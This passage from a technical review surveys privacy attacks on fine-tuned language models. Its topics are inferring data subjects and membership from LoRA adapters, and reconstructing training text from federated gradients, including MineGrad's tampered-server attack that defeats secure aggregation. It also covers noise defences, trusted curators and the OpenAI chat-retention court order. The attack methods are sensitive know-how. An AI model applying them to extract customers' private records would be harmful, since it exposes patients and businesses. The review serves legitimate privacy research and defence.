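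The case for PriPert therefore rests on the attacks Fan and Wang ran. ActInv compares angles, which they say makes it insensitive to the zeros, but none of their attackers used PriPert's rule for choosing what to delete. A provider that knew the rule could apply it to its own guesses before comparing them with the activations it received. Formally calibrated noise, such as Split-and-Denoise adds to embeddings, has a guarantee that holds even when the provider knows exactly how the customer generates the noise.

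## What a finished adapter reveals about its training data

A customer that fine-tunes a model on its own machines sends the provider only the finished adapter, with no activations during training. The provider can then run any text through the base model with and without the adapter and compare the results. If the customer publishes the adapter on a model-sharing site, anyone can do the same.

An adapter blends the effects of thousands of training examples, so an attack like ActInv has no single text to search for. Researchers have had more success inferring narrower facts, such as what the data was about or whether it included a particular record.

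### The subject of the data

In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 public datasets from five subject areas (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and fiction). Rane then tested whether a simple classifier, trained only on adapters from other datasets, could identify an adapter's subject area. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

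The classifier was right 42% of the time using only summary statistics of the weights, mostly the size of the changes in each layer. Rane also ran each adapted model on 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." The classifier reached 61% with the activations from these runs and 64% with only the text of the answers, so anyone who can query the model can run this attack without the adapter file.

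Rane had predicted the opposite order, with the weights revealing the most. The weights probably did poorly because the statistics recorded how much each layer changed but not in which direction. Even the 42% is uncertain, because resampling whole datasets gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%. The intervals for activations and answers both start at 42%, well above chance.

The classifier was much better at recognising adapters trained on the same dataset. It matched them correctly at least 98% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, even when one adapter was trained on a fresh sample of the dataset. A provider couldn't name a private dataset this way, because it would need another adapter trained on the same data. But it could probably link two adapters from one source, such as one a customer uploaded under its own name and another the customer published anonymously.

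Reading more from the weights requires dealing with a quirk of LoRA. For any invertible matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

so two adapter files with completely different numbers can make exactly the same change to the model. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity by rewriting each product as a sum of simple parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, which are essentially the same no matter how the file stores the product. Han and colleagues trained a network on many adapters with known training data to predict attributes of that data from these parts.

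The measure of success was AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen adapter with some attribute than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network predicted facial attributes with an AUC of 0.90 for image-generating adapters trained on photographs of faces, but reached only 0.61 for text adapters trained on comments expressing particular emotions.

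For text, running the adapted model reveals more than these ways of reading its weights, and a provider that hosts the adapter can always run it. How much harm this does depends on what the provider already knows. A provider gains nothing by learning that a hospital's data is medical, but a drug company might want to hide that it had started work on a new disease. Rane's five subject areas are much broader than a single disease, and Rane expects finer distinctions to be harder to make.

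### Whether a particular record was in the data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the customer trained on it. The answer can be sensitive even though the attacker learns no new text. If a diabetes clinic trains an adapter on its patients' notes, anyone who can confirm that Anna's note was among them learns that Anna is a patient there.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a record, which measures how badly the model predicts the record's tokens on average. Loss tends to be lower on records the model has trained on, but it is also low on any text made of stock phrases, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data.

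Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, use the public base model to correct for this. In its simplest form, their score for a record x is the amount by which the adapter reduced the loss:

score(x) = loss(x; base model) − loss(x; base model with adapter)

Suppose two notes both have a loss of 1.5 with the adapter. Without it, the first had a loss of 1.6 because it consists of standard wording, and the second had a loss of 2.4. Their scores, measured as the drop in loss, are 0.1 and 0.9, so the second is much more likely to have been in the training data. Some earlier studies found LoRA adapters resistant to membership inference, but Ran and colleagues argue that those studies overlooked this comparison with the base model. An adapter is useless without its base model, so an attacker who has the adapter can nearly always get the base model too.

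The attacks were tested on Llama-2 7B adapters trained on three datasets: 10,000 news articles (AG News), 10,000 chatbot conversations (OAsst) and 8,000 medical exam questions (MedQA). Training took three passes over the data, which kept the loss on unseen text fairly low. The strongest attack focused on the tokens hardest for the model to predict and compared the result with the base model's. Its AUC was 0.765 on AG News, 0.721 on OAsst and 0.775 on MedQA. Without the base model for comparison, its AUC fell to 0.735, 0.687 and 0.689.

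An AUC of 0.775 means that, given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack scores the training record higher 77.5% of the time. It doesn't mean the attacker can be 77.5% sure about Anna's note. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off sorts about 70% of each group correctly. An attacker who initially saw a 50% chance that Anna's note was in the data would be about 70% sure after a positive result. If the attacker were checking a long list on which only one person in 100 was a patient, a positive result would raise the probability from 1% to just over 2%.

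Attackers can do better by accusing only the records with the highest scores. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that checks short stretches of a record for signs of memorisation. Against a rank-32 adapter, it identified 4.8% of the training records while wrongly accusing 1% of the other records. An older attack identified 1.8% at the same error rate. If half of the candidates were in the training data, about 83% of the new attack's accusations would be correct. The attack would miss most training records, but it can provide fairly strong evidence about the few that the adapter memorised best.

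Ran and colleagues tried four defences that the customer can apply during training. Dropout randomly switches off part of the network at each step. Weight decay penalises large weights. The other two defences are differentially private training and leaving the adapter off the "gate" and "up" matrices in each layer. The table gives the AUC of the best attack that used the base model for comparison.

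| Defence | AG News | OAsst | MedQA | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (5% dropout) | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 | |
| Weight decay | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 | Almost none |
| 95% dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 | Slightly worse predictions on MedQA |
| No adapter on gate and up matrices | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 | Moderately worse predictions on MedQA |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.520 | Worse predictions, 7 to 31 times the training time |

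Weight decay did not reduce the risk. Ran and colleagues recommend dropout and leaving out the two matrices, because both reduced the risk substantially with little loss of quality. They consider differential privacy impractical, although it made the attacks little better than random guessing.

Only differential privacy limits what future attacks can do, and at ε = 10 that limit is very loose. The near-random results at this setting are therefore due more to weak attacks than to the guarantee. Dropout gives customers no guarantee, and a better attack could undo much of its benefit.

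### Public text that trains a similar model

An attacker who has no candidate records can still look for text that would affect the model in a similar way to the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the overall direction in which training moved the model, then search a collection of public text for examples that would move it the same way.

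The attacker first uses the fine-tuned model to label every public text, for example as sports or business news. For each labelled text, the attacker calculates how training on it would change the model's last layer. The attacker then picks texts one at a time so that their combined effect lines up with the real difference in weights. Choosing the texts that match best individually works badly because they tend to resemble one another.

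In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on 10,000 AG News articles, then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. A new model trained on randomly chosen passages classified news with 65% accuracy. Training on the selected passages raised this to 80%, compared with 88% for the real articles. The method also helped on other tasks but fell further short of the real data. Accuracy at sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories rose from 40% to 60%, compared with 88% for the real data.

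This attack finds substitutes for the private text rather than recovering it. None of the AG News articles were in the Wikipedia pool, so the method couldn't have returned one. The selected passages were only slightly closer in meaning to the articles than random passages were. On a measure of the distance between two collections of text, random passages scored 1.11, selected passages 1.07, and a sample of 1,000 of the real articles 0.685.

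A customer whose data gives it a commercial advantage would lose the most, since a competitor could train a similar model without that data. Patients named in the data would lose little unless their records were also in the public pool. When Morris and colleagues mixed the real training articles into the pool, the selected data came closer to the real dataset as the share of real articles grew. They conclude that an attacker may be able to locate leaked training data this way.

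These tests used fully fine-tuned models. LoRA adapters usually leave the model's output layer unchanged, so an attacker would have to modify the method to use other layers.

### Getting private text out

An adapter can store a lot of text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this capacity by training adapters on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each sequence of 64 tokens contained 704 bits of information. If the trained model needed only 100 bits to encode a sequence, for example, the adapter must have stored the other 604.

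Adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a very small model, and 2 to 2.5 bits on two Qwen2.5 models. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million trainable parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold 10 megabytes, or well over a million words of plain text.

Ordinary training isn't designed to fill this space, so Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in a more realistic dataset. They trained a rank-4 adapter to answer questions about fictional staff records, and some of the answers were random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. An attacker who asked the right question would still face the equivalent of about four million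 equally likely answers for a number that appeared once, and about six for one that appeared 16 times.

The training method also affects what the model memorizes. Tan and colleagues tried a form of reinforcement learning in which the model receives only rewards for its own answers, never the correct answers. The model stored none of the secrets because it almost never guessed them and so had almost nothing to learn from.

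In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues tested whether such storage lets an attacker extract real text. They mixed medical records from a collection covering 296 patients into the training data and repeated 30% of the records ten times. They then prompted the finished models with the first 10 to 500 tokens of a record and checked whether they produced the next 50. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with retraining every weight, but the models still reproduced text from some records, particularly when the records were repeated or the prompts were long. Before fine-tuning, the models completed fewer than 0.06% of the test passages word for word.

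By contrast, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that LoRA adapters reproduced almost none of their training text in tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. Bossy and colleagues tested with repeated records and long prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

An attacker may not need the beginning of the text if the adapter encodes a single document. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, studied adapters made from "skills", which are written instructions for carrying out a particular kind of task. They trained a second small adapter that runs on top of the first and prompts the combined model to write out the instructions. The result depended heavily on how the first adapter had learned them:

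- From rank-64 adapters trained to recite a document word for word, they recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions.
- From adapters trained only on answers that a model had written with the document in front of it, they recovered 1% to 2%, less than they got by attaching the wrong adapter.

Fine-tuning on private records falls somewhere between the two cases. The model often learns to predict the records themselves, as in the recitation case, but it trains on thousands of them a few times each instead of on one document many times. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of a clinic's notes someone could recover.

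Private rules can leak through a model's behaviour even when their text can't be recovered. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to play a text-based household game with an arbitrary habit, such as typing "inventory" just before the winning move. An AI agent that could run the model with and without the adapter worked out the habit in 10 of 12 sessions. A provider might similarly discover a company's unwritten rule for deciding which complaints to escalate.

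None of these studies started with an ordinary adapter trained on many private records and recovered those records without prior knowledge of them. Bossy and colleagues supplied the beginning of each record, Tan and colleagues asked for each secret by name, and Swadha and colleagues recovered most of a document only when the adapter had memorized it. Recovery is a greater risk with updates sent during federated fine-tuning, because each update may reflect only a few examples. Attackers have recovered exact text from such updates.

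### Rank, repetition and dataset size

A higher rank lets an adapter store more, and attacks generally work better as rank increases. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the total amount stored grew slightly faster than the number of parameters between ranks 1 and 16. *SOFT* (2025) reports that higher ranks can make membership inference easier, although LoRA still leaked less than full fine-tuning when both reached the same performance. Swadha and colleagues recovered more from recitation adapters as rank increased, even though the rank-16 versions already reproduced their documents perfectly, so a higher rank can also make stored text easier to extract. Rank did not affect the subject area that Rane's classifier inferred from a model's answers.

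The effect on membership inference eventually levels off. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), the attack stopped improving at about rank 50, possibly because the adapter had nothing left to memorise. The paper rejects this explanation because the adapter had 52 million parameters, while the embeddings of the training text contained over 500 million numbers. That comparison greatly overstates the amount of data, since anyone can look up the embeddings from the tokens. The dataset had about 110,000 tokens, which is less than 2 million bits. A rank-50 adapter could hold about 28 million bits, even at the 0.53 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for an attention-only adapter.

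What an adapter reveals also depends on where the customer places it. The AUC that Ran and colleagues measured dropped when they left out the gate and up matrices, which belong to the part of each layer that transforms each token separately after the attention step. This fits with Tan and colleagues' finding, on one Qwen2.5 model, that adapters on this part stored more than four times as much as attention adapters of about the same size.

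Repetition has a stronger effect than rank in several of these tests. After ten passes over the data instead of three, Ran and colleagues' best attacks came close to an AUC of 1, especially on Llama-2. By then the adapters were also getting worse at predicting unseen text, so stopping earlier would have improved both privacy and quality. Duplicates act much like extra passes, since a record that appears four times in the dataset is seen 12 times in three passes. Customers may not realise how often a standard letter or a copied patient history recurs in their files.

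A larger dataset offers some protection, but only once it exceeds what the adapter can store. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. Real text is much easier to compress than random tokens, and most adapters are much larger than that one. A clinic with 8,000 notes of 150 words each has about 1.2 million words, which would fit in the 10 megabytes that Tan and colleagues estimate a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model can store. Limited capacity wouldn't prevent that adapter from memorising all the notes, so the number of times each note is repeated in training matters more.

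## Recovering training text from the updates of federated fine-tuning

In federated fine-tuning, a single update may reflect only a few records. Because of how training computes the update, it can expose far more of those records' text than a finished adapter would.

### Why an update gives away its inputs

Training adjusts a layer's weights using the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, the gradient of the error L is

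∂L/∂W = XᵀE

Here each row of X is the input vector of one token that passed through the layer. The matching row of E holds that token's error signals, which measure how the error would change with each of the layer's outputs for that token. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the input vectors.

Suppose a model uses vectors of only three numbers, and a customer trains it on two tokens: "Anna", with the vector (1, 0, 2), and "diabetes", with the vector (0, 1, 1). The layer has two outputs, and the error signals are (1, 2) for "Anna" and (3, −1) for "diabetes". The two columns of the gradient are:

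- 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 3, 5)
- 2 × (1, 0, 2) − 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 3)

The server receives (1, 3, 5) and (2, −1, 3). It doesn't have the error signals, so it can't recover the input vectors directly from these sums. But in both columns the third number is twice the first plus the second, and the same must be true of the two input vectors. The server can therefore test every token in the vocabulary against this rule. "Anna" passes because 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, and "diabetes" passes because 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. If "asthma" has the vector (1, 1, 1), it fails because 2 × 1 + 1 is 3, not 1.

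The input vectors lie in the subspace spanned by the gradient's columns. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a text of 200 tokens defines a subspace of at most 200 dimensions, and the vector of a token that wasn't in the text almost certainly lies outside it.

The test stops working when the inputs span all the available dimensions. If the toy layer had three outputs and the text also contained "asthma", the three columns of the gradient would normally span all three dimensions, so every vector would pass. A finished adapter has usually been trained on far more inputs than it takes to reach this limit, but a single update may use far fewer.

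### From guessing to exact recovery

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) recovered sentences by starting with random embeddings and adjusting them until they produced the same gradient as the private text. Later attacks used language models to guide the guesses, but recovered little from batches of more than a few short texts. *DAGER* (2024) replaced the guessing with the vocabulary test described above and was the first to recover whole batches of text exactly.

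DAGER applies the test in two layers. In the first attention layer, each input vector depends only on the token and sometimes its position, so the test produces a list of the tokens in the batch. In the second layer, a token's vector also depends on the tokens before it, so the server can test the beginnings of sentences. If "Anna" is a possible first token, the server computes the second-layer vectors for "Anna has", "Anna type" and so on, keeps the sequences that pass, and extends each by another token.

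The attack recovered batches of 128 short texts from LLaMA-2 7B almost perfectly. Its ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many of the individual words it recovered, were between 98.2 and 99.7 out of 100. The much smaller GPT-2 leaked less. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the score was 98 for a batch of 32 but 2.8 for a batch of 64. These reviews average about 21 words, so 64 of them contain around 1,340 words, while GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 numbers, more than the roughly 2,700 words in 128 reviews, so a larger model can leak more text in one update.

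Customers often train for several steps before uploading, but this provides little protection. *DAGER* reports a score of 95.4 even when a customer trained GPT-2 on 16 reviews ten times, in batches of four, and uploaded only the total change to the model.

### UTR, an attack on bottleneck adapters

Those customers were retraining the model's own weights. With adapters, those weights stay frozen, so the server never receives the gradients that DAGER normally uses. Many people have considered this a privacy benefit of adapters.

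Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, tested this belief on bottleneck adapters. Unlike LoRA, these are small networks inserted between the model's existing layers. Each adapter compresses a token's vector to fewer numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and expands the result back to the original size. Their attack, UTR, assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows the full model and sees each customer's gradients separately.

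UTR first works out which words the batch contains. It uses an adapter placed directly after the embedding table, so the adapter's inputs are the embeddings of the customer's tokens. Each neuron in the compressing layer has weights and a bias, which is a single number. If only one token activates a neuron, the gradient of the weights is the token's embedding multiplied by an error signal, and the gradient of the bias is that error signal. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the embedding exactly. If several tokens activate the neuron, the result is a weighted combination of their embeddings. The server collects one such vector from each neuron and tests whether the embedding of each word in the vocabulary lies in the space these vectors span, as in the toy example.

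The result is an unordered bag of words, which UTR then assembles into sentences. It adds one word at a time and discards sequences that repeat a word, break grammatical rules or make little sense. It runs each remaining candidate through the model and checks whether the activations lie in the space defined by the gradients of the next adapter. In one example with a batch of two sentences, it assembled a single bag of words into "The child was never deceived" and "Jason persuaded Medea that she should desert her family".

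On Qwen2.5-7B, UTR scored 100 for both individual words and pairs of neighbouring words, in batches of 16 to 128 texts from three datasets. These were CoLA, a set of short example sentences from linguistics, and two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. On GPT2-Large, it scored 100 on CoLA at every batch size, but on both sets of reviews its score fell from 100 at a batch size of 32 to zero at 64.

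Of the two explanations Chen and colleagues suggest for the failures, the width of the adapter is more convincing. Each neuron in the compressing layer contributes one vector, so an adapter with 640 neurons can define a space of at most 640 dimensions, and the server can identify at most 640 different tokens. The adapters in the main tests had half as many neurons as the model's vectors had dimensions, or 640 for GPT2-Large and roughly 2,000 for Qwen2.5-7B. In 1,280 further trials, the amount recovered stayed slightly below the number of neurons. The other explanation is that GPT-2's left-to-right attention may be responsible, but Qwen2.5-7B also reads from left to right, although their paper lists it as bidirectional.

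Sixty-four Rotten Tomatoes reviews contain about 1,340 words, more than twice the width of GPT2-Large's adapter, while 64 CoLA sentences contain only about 490. A batch of 128 CoLA sentences contains about 990 words, but repeated words count only once in the word bag, so the batch might still fit within the adapter's width.

The sentence check is harder to reconcile with this limit, because the same word has different activations in different contexts. UTR may get around the limit by accepting approximate matches. Chen and colleagues found that recovery stayed close to perfect as batches grew when the test used a loose tolerance, but collapsed when the tolerance was strict.

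A customer can therefore reduce the leak by using a narrower adapter or a larger batch, though a narrower adapter has less capacity to learn the task. Removing the adapter that follows the embedding table would block the word-bag stage as described.

Chen and colleagues ran only the first two layers of each model, because their graphics card couldn't hold the rest. The inputs to the early adapters don't depend on later layers, so this weakens the results less than it might seem. A more important restriction is that UTR doesn't apply directly to LoRA, which has no separate compressing layer with biases and an activation function.

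### MineGrad, an attack on LoRA updates

A LoRA matrix of rank r gives the server at most r independent gradient vectors. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that DAGER can use these only if the batch contains no more tokens than the rank. *DAGER* reports scores of 94 to 95 at rank 256, but ranks of 64 or less are more common, and at rank 4 even a short sentence has too many tokens. Low rank therefore protects against this attack when the server follows the protocol.

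MineGrad gets around this by having the server break them. The server needs one customer's LoRA gradients from a single round. It must also tamper with the pretrained model before sending it out, and with the LoRA matrices it sends at the start of the round. This attacker is stronger than the honest-but-curious provider in most of the attacks described so far.

The attack relies on position vectors, which models such as BERT add to each token's embedding to record where it is in the text. The server assigns each position its own two coordinates and sets them to 100 and −100 in that position's vector. It then sets up the attention layers to pass tokens through almost unchanged, and chooses LoRA matrices that make each gradient vector a weighted sum of the token vectors. A token's weight depends on the product of its values in the targeted position's two coordinates. This product is about 10,000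 in magnitude for the token at that position and tiny by comparison for all the others.

Each gradient vector is then almost exactly a multiple of one token's vector. The server divides by a constant it knows, subtracts the position vector, and looks up the token. A LoRA matrix of rank r can reveal r tokens, and the server can target different positions in different layers. With rank 4, four layers are enough for 16 tokens.

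Sami and colleagues tested this setup on five text classification datasets. With 16-token texts, the attack recovered the text perfectly or nearly perfectly on RoBERTa and BERT-base, and reached a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.91 out of 1 on BERT-large. A higher rank improved recovery when the attack used a single layer, but rank 2 with several layers worked as well as rank 16 with one, so choosing a low rank is not enough to stop the attack.

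The attack was less accurate on longer texts, probably because the additional tokens contaminated the weighted sums. When it still targeted 16 tokens but the text had 32, it recovered about 80% of its targets. The server could increase this share by replacing the model's word embeddings with random ones that are easier to tell apart.

Larger batches also made recovery harder. The attack recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of eight texts, but only 42% to 52% from batches of 64. For a batch, the server recovers the average of the embeddings at each position and looks for the words that best match it. The server can then learn which words were, say, third in some text, but not which text each came from, so a recovered token reveals less than it would if the batch were a single sentence.

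### Tests against secure aggregation and other defences

Sami and colleagues defeated secure aggregation, which should make this attack harder because the server receives only the sum of all the customers' updates. They sent the malicious LoRA matrices to the targeted customer and matrices filled with zeros to everyone else. The gradient of each LoRA matrix depends on the other matrix in the pair, so when both are zero, both gradients are zero. The sum then equals the target's update.

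With 16-token texts, the attack recovered 100% of the tokens with either 25 or 100 customers. It could also target two customers at once by using layers 1 to 4 for one and layers 5 to 8 for the other. The cryptography worked as intended in these tests, but secure aggregation also depends on trusting the server to send everyone the same model.

Setting the smallest 99% of gradient values to zero had no effect on the attack, because most of the values the attack doesn't need were already zero. Randomly dropping attention connections during training weakened the attack somewhat. It recovered 92% to 95% of tokens at a dropout rate of 10%, and 58% to 63% at 40%.

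MineGrad's most obvious weakness is that the tampered model doesn't work. Its final layer gives nearly all the probability to one category regardless of the text, so a customer who tried it on a few examples before training would probably notice. A customer who expects a public model could also compare the files with the published version. Sami and colleagues reply that federated training often runs unmonitored in the background, and that the attack needs only one round, so the server may already have the text by the time anyone notices the poor accuracy.

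A server that can choose the model's design may not need to tamper with any weights. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studied image models fine-tuned with LoRA, where the server openly asks customers to train extra position vectors in each layer. The gradients of these vectors show where each part of an image belongs, and using them made the reconstructions much more accurate. The extra vectors didn't harm the model's performance, so customers would have little reason to object to them. The request would also be much harder to recognise as an attack than a model that has stopped working. The experiments covered only images.

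### Long documents and large batches

Many of the tests above used texts of a sentence or two, but a clinic's notes may run to hundreds of words. A few such notes can contain more tokens than the model's vectors have dimensions, and the vocabulary test starts to fail at that point.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attack assumes an honest-but-curious server and gradients from the full model, so it doesn't show that LoRA updates leak in the same way. It ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradient instead of requiring an exact match, and examines each attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) separately. It then uses the best tokens to build many candidate texts, using the language model to favour the more fluent ones.

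To decide which candidates were really in the batch, SOMP treats the observed gradient as a sum of the gradients of individual texts:

1. Compute the gradient that each candidate would produce.
2. Pick the candidate whose gradient points most nearly in the same direction as the observed one.
3. Work out how much of the observed gradient the chosen candidates explain, and subtract it.
4. Repeat with the remainder until it is close to zero or the number of chosen texts equals the batch size.

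Li and Li found that leaving out this selection procedure hurt the results more than leaving out any other part of the attack.

In one test on long documents, the customer trained GPT-J-6B on batches of 16 IMDB film reviews, each cut to at most 512 tokens. SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER scored 31.6. The paper labels these scores ROUGE-L, but its appendix repeats the table's values for smaller batches and labels them ROUGE-2, which measures matching pairs of neighbouring words. It's unclear which label is right, but the gap is large either way. SOMP's advantage was much smaller on short texts.

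Li and Li also report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. Mixing more records into each update makes recovery less accurate, but no batch size makes it impossible in principle. Even a partly garbled medical note could reveal a name and a diagnosis.

### How much noise stops the attacks

Zhu and colleagues tried adding noise to gradients in their original work. Their attack failed only when the noise variance reached about 0.01, which lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 76% to 45%.

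Later attacks differ greatly in how much noise they can withstand. On single reviews with GPT-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 cut SOMP's ROUGE-1 score to 27, and a standard deviation of 0.0005 cut it to 10. MineGrad remained accurate with a standard deviation of 1, which is 10,000 times the level that cut SOMP's score to 27. The models and tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the large values that MineGrad's server plants in the model, which amplify the gradients. With the settings that Sami and colleagues used, their formula gives each useful gradient vector a length of about 400.

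This may also be why MineGrad failed when the customer clipped gradients to 1. Clipping that shrinks a whole vector preserves its direction, though, so a server might be able to restore the original scale from the position values it planted. If the customer also added noise after clipping, the amplification would no longer help, because the clipped signal would be small no matter how large the original gradient was.

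Chen and colleagues tested UTR on gradients clipped to length 1 with Gaussian noise added. They varied the noise multiplier σ, which is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping limit. The table gives the share of individual words that UTR recovered.

| Noise multiplier σ | BERT | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| 1.5 | About 15% | About 13% | About 0% |
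| 2.0 | Under 2% | Under 2% | About 0% |
| 3.0 | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

The paper's text gives lower noise thresholds than its table. The text reports recovery below 2% at σ = 1.0, a setting missing from the table, and 0% at σ = 1.5, where the table reports about 15% for BERT. In both, σ = 2 almost completely stops the attack. Neither shows where between 0.01 and 1 the protection begins, which is the range a customer would most want to know about.

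Chen and colleagues' measurements don't establish their conclusion that noise strong enough to stop UTR makes the model unusable. The attack stopped at σ = 2, but they don't report BERT's accuracy at that level. Accuracy was about 81% with almost no noise and 69% at σ = 10, so stopping the attack could lower accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 12 percentage points.

Discarding small gradient values was a less effective defense. UTR still recovered about 65% of words when 90% of the values were discarded, and about 25% when 99% were.

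In Chen and colleagues' noise test, the server adds the noise after receiving and combining the customers' gradients. This can protect customers from outsiders who see only the finished model or the noised total. It can't protect them from the server, which is the attacker UTR assumes, because the server can run the attack on the original gradients before adding noise. The figures in the table still measure how well UTR works on noisy gradients, but a customer gets that protection against the server only by adding the noise before uploading.

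## The trusted third party and how reliance on it fails

Under central differential privacy, as in Chen and colleagues' noise test, someone has to see the true values before adding the noise. Mahawaga Arachchige, Bertok and colleagues (2019) argue in *Local Differential Privacy for Deep Learning* that needing a "trusted curator" makes central methods unsuitable for commercial machine-learning services, because customers would have to upload their original data.

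The curator could be the provider itself or an outside company. Other designs give a third party a narrower job:

| Role | What it receives | What customers rely on it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Curator | The true data or updates | Add the agreed noise, and not keep, leak or misuse the originals |
| Aggregator | The sum of the customers' updates | Send everyone the same honest model, and combine the updates of enough real customers |
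| Shuffler | Noised messages and their senders' names | Forget who sent which message |
| Maker of secure hardware | Nothing directly | Build chips that keep the machine's owner out |
| Dealer of randomness | Nothing about the data | Give each side its own random numbers and never the other side's |

### The accuracy a curator offers

Customers have a good reason to want a curator. Suppose n customers each clip an update to length C, and let s be the noise multiplier, the standard deviation of the noise divided by C. The curator adds up the true updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation sC to each coordinate of the total, and divides by n:

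central noise in the average = sC / n

Without a curator, each customer adds noise with standard deviation sC to its own update before sending it. These n lots of noise are independent and partly cancel out, so their sum has a standard deviation of sC√n. Dividing by n gives

local noise in the average = sC / √n

The local average is therefore √n times noisier, which is 10 times for 100 customers and 100 times for 10,000. The table shows the effect on an update of 10,000 numbers with C = 1 and s = 10. At this setting, an observer who sees one noised update and has to choose between two candidates as far apart as clipping allows picks the right one 54% of the time.

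| Customers | Central noise per coordinate | Local noise per coordinate | Total length of central noise | Total length of local noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The average of the true updates has length at most 1. With 10,000 customers, the curator's noise could be small compared with this average, while the local noise is at least ten times as long as the average. With 100 customers, even the curator's noise is too strong. A local scheme needs 10,000 customers to match the accuracy of a curator with 100, and 100 million to match a curator with 10,000.

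This calculation assumes that the noise protects a customer's whole update. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) describes how a customer can protect single records by running differentially private stochastic gradient descent itself. The customer adds noise once to the sum of m clipped gradients and divides by m. The noise in the upload then shrinks in proportion to m, so the customer's own averaging provides some of the noise reduction that a curator's would. A hospital with thousands of records loses much less accuracy with this method than a person with one.

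### A court order to keep deleted chats

A curator may intend to delete the true values and still be unable to. This happened to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI had made the kind of promise a curator makes, though it wasn't adding noise on anyone's behalf. It told ChatGPT users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, and it made a similar promise to businesses that send text to its models through its API.

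The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its chat logs as evidence. In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make the company preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

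OpenAI (2025) described its commitments to API customers as "ironclad" in its objection to the order. A footnote in the same document quotes the company's existing policy, which promises to remove their data after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them".

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to most API customers. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or to API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose text OpenAI says it never stores. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. In late October, OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September because the newspapers continued to demand it. The company said only a small legal and security team could access this data.

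In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats from the tens of billions that it keeps in the ordinary course of business, a separate set from the preserved chats. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the court: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the chats. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but the district judge found that the privacy interests in that case were far greater, partly because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their chats voluntarily.

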